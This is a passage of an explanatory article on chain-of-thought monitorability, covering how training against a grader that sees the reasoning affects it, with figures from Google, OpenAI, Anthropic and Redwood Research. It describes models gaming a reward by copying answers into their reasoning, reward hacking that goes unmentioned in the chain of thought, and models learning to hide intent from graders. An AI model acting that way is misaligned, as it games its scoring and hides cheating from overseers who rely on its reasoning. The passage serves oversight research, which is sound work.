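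*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found that a model can exploit the mutual-information reward simply by copying the answer into its chain of thought, which makes the answer easy to predict without explaining it. Under one adversarial prompt, 55.1% of the chains of thought contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 3.8% under the standard prompt. Legibility stayed almost perfect, at 3.96 out of 4, while coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52.

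With the standard prompt, training on this reward alone gave 81.6% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for training on correct answers. The first model wasn't rewarded for correct answers, so the gap isn't necessarily another legibility tax. With the two adversarial prompts, training on the same reward gave 90% and 91.3%, so more informative reasoning doesn't have to lower accuracy by ten points.

### When a grader sees the chain of thought

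Rewarding the chain of thought for how it looks to a grader is riskier. In a 2025 passage that thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI warned that such training may improve performance in the short run but can teach a model to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended against applying strong pressure of this kind to its most advanced models.

In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures on this from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In the passage that Cheng quotes, the share of reward hacks not mentioned in the chain of thought rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

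Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, so the model was not cheating less, even though words related to hacking became 61% less common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start, the number the model did not mention grew from 112 to about 459. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the mentions fell because the grader could see the reasoning.

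A readability score might not have revealed this, because leaving out an admission of cheating does not make the remaining sentences harder to read.

OpenAI's experience with accidental grading seems to suggest the opposite. An automated search of its past training runs found that some graders (language models that scored a model's work) had been able to see the model's chain of thought. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees.

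OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the monitorability score Guan and colleagues introduced stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the monitorability score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

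The two findings are compatible, mainly because training probably put very different amounts of pressure on the text. A grader can change the chain of thought only if it sees the text and gives a different score because of it. Redwood Research suggests a rough rule that the effect is proportional to how often the grader sees the text and how much the text affects the reward. Suppose a developer trains on 10 million attempts, a grader sees the chain of thought in 1.5% of them, and what it sees causes 1% of the spread in rewards. By this rule, the pressure is about the same as in 1,500 attempts where the reward depended on the chain of thought alone. A small run could easily exceed that if its grader sees every chain of thought and its scores depend heavily on what it sees.

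This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because neither company has published enough for others to calculate the pressure in its case. OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret, and Redwood Research points out that even a tiny fraction of that training might exceed the amount used in most published experiments on the subject.

The two companies also measured different things. Google counted reward hacks that the text did not mention, in a run where reward hacks were evidently common enough to count. OpenAI's score covers many kinds of behaviour, so it could stay constant while one rare kind of admission disappeared. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score each time. That would be 15 attempts in every million. In a very large run, this would be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning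 the wish, and OpenAI's overall score might not change.

The graders' scores don't rule out such an effect. Two graders that cannot see the chain of thought might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions are worded slightly differently, so OpenAI's comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing it. OpenAI ran separate experiments on how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any of the released models did. OpenAI found no substantial change in properties such as how confident the text sounded, but less grading might be enough to change a habit of admitting to bad motives.

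Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake on a larger share of its training. A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function during training, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

Rewards for final answers can affect the chain of thought even when graders never see it. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on outputs alone taught a model to obscure its reasoning, even on new tasks. A developer who rewards readable final answers therefore still needs to check how the chain of thought has changed.

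Researchers can directly test whether training for readability makes the chain of thought less informative by training several copies of one model with the same readability reward and showing the grader the chain of thought in none, 1.5%, 10% or all of the attempts. The tasks should offer ways to cheat that the researchers can detect from the results alone. If the share of cheating that goes unmentioned in the chain of thought rises with the grader's access, while legibility scores stay level or improve, the training has made the text easier to read by making it less informative.
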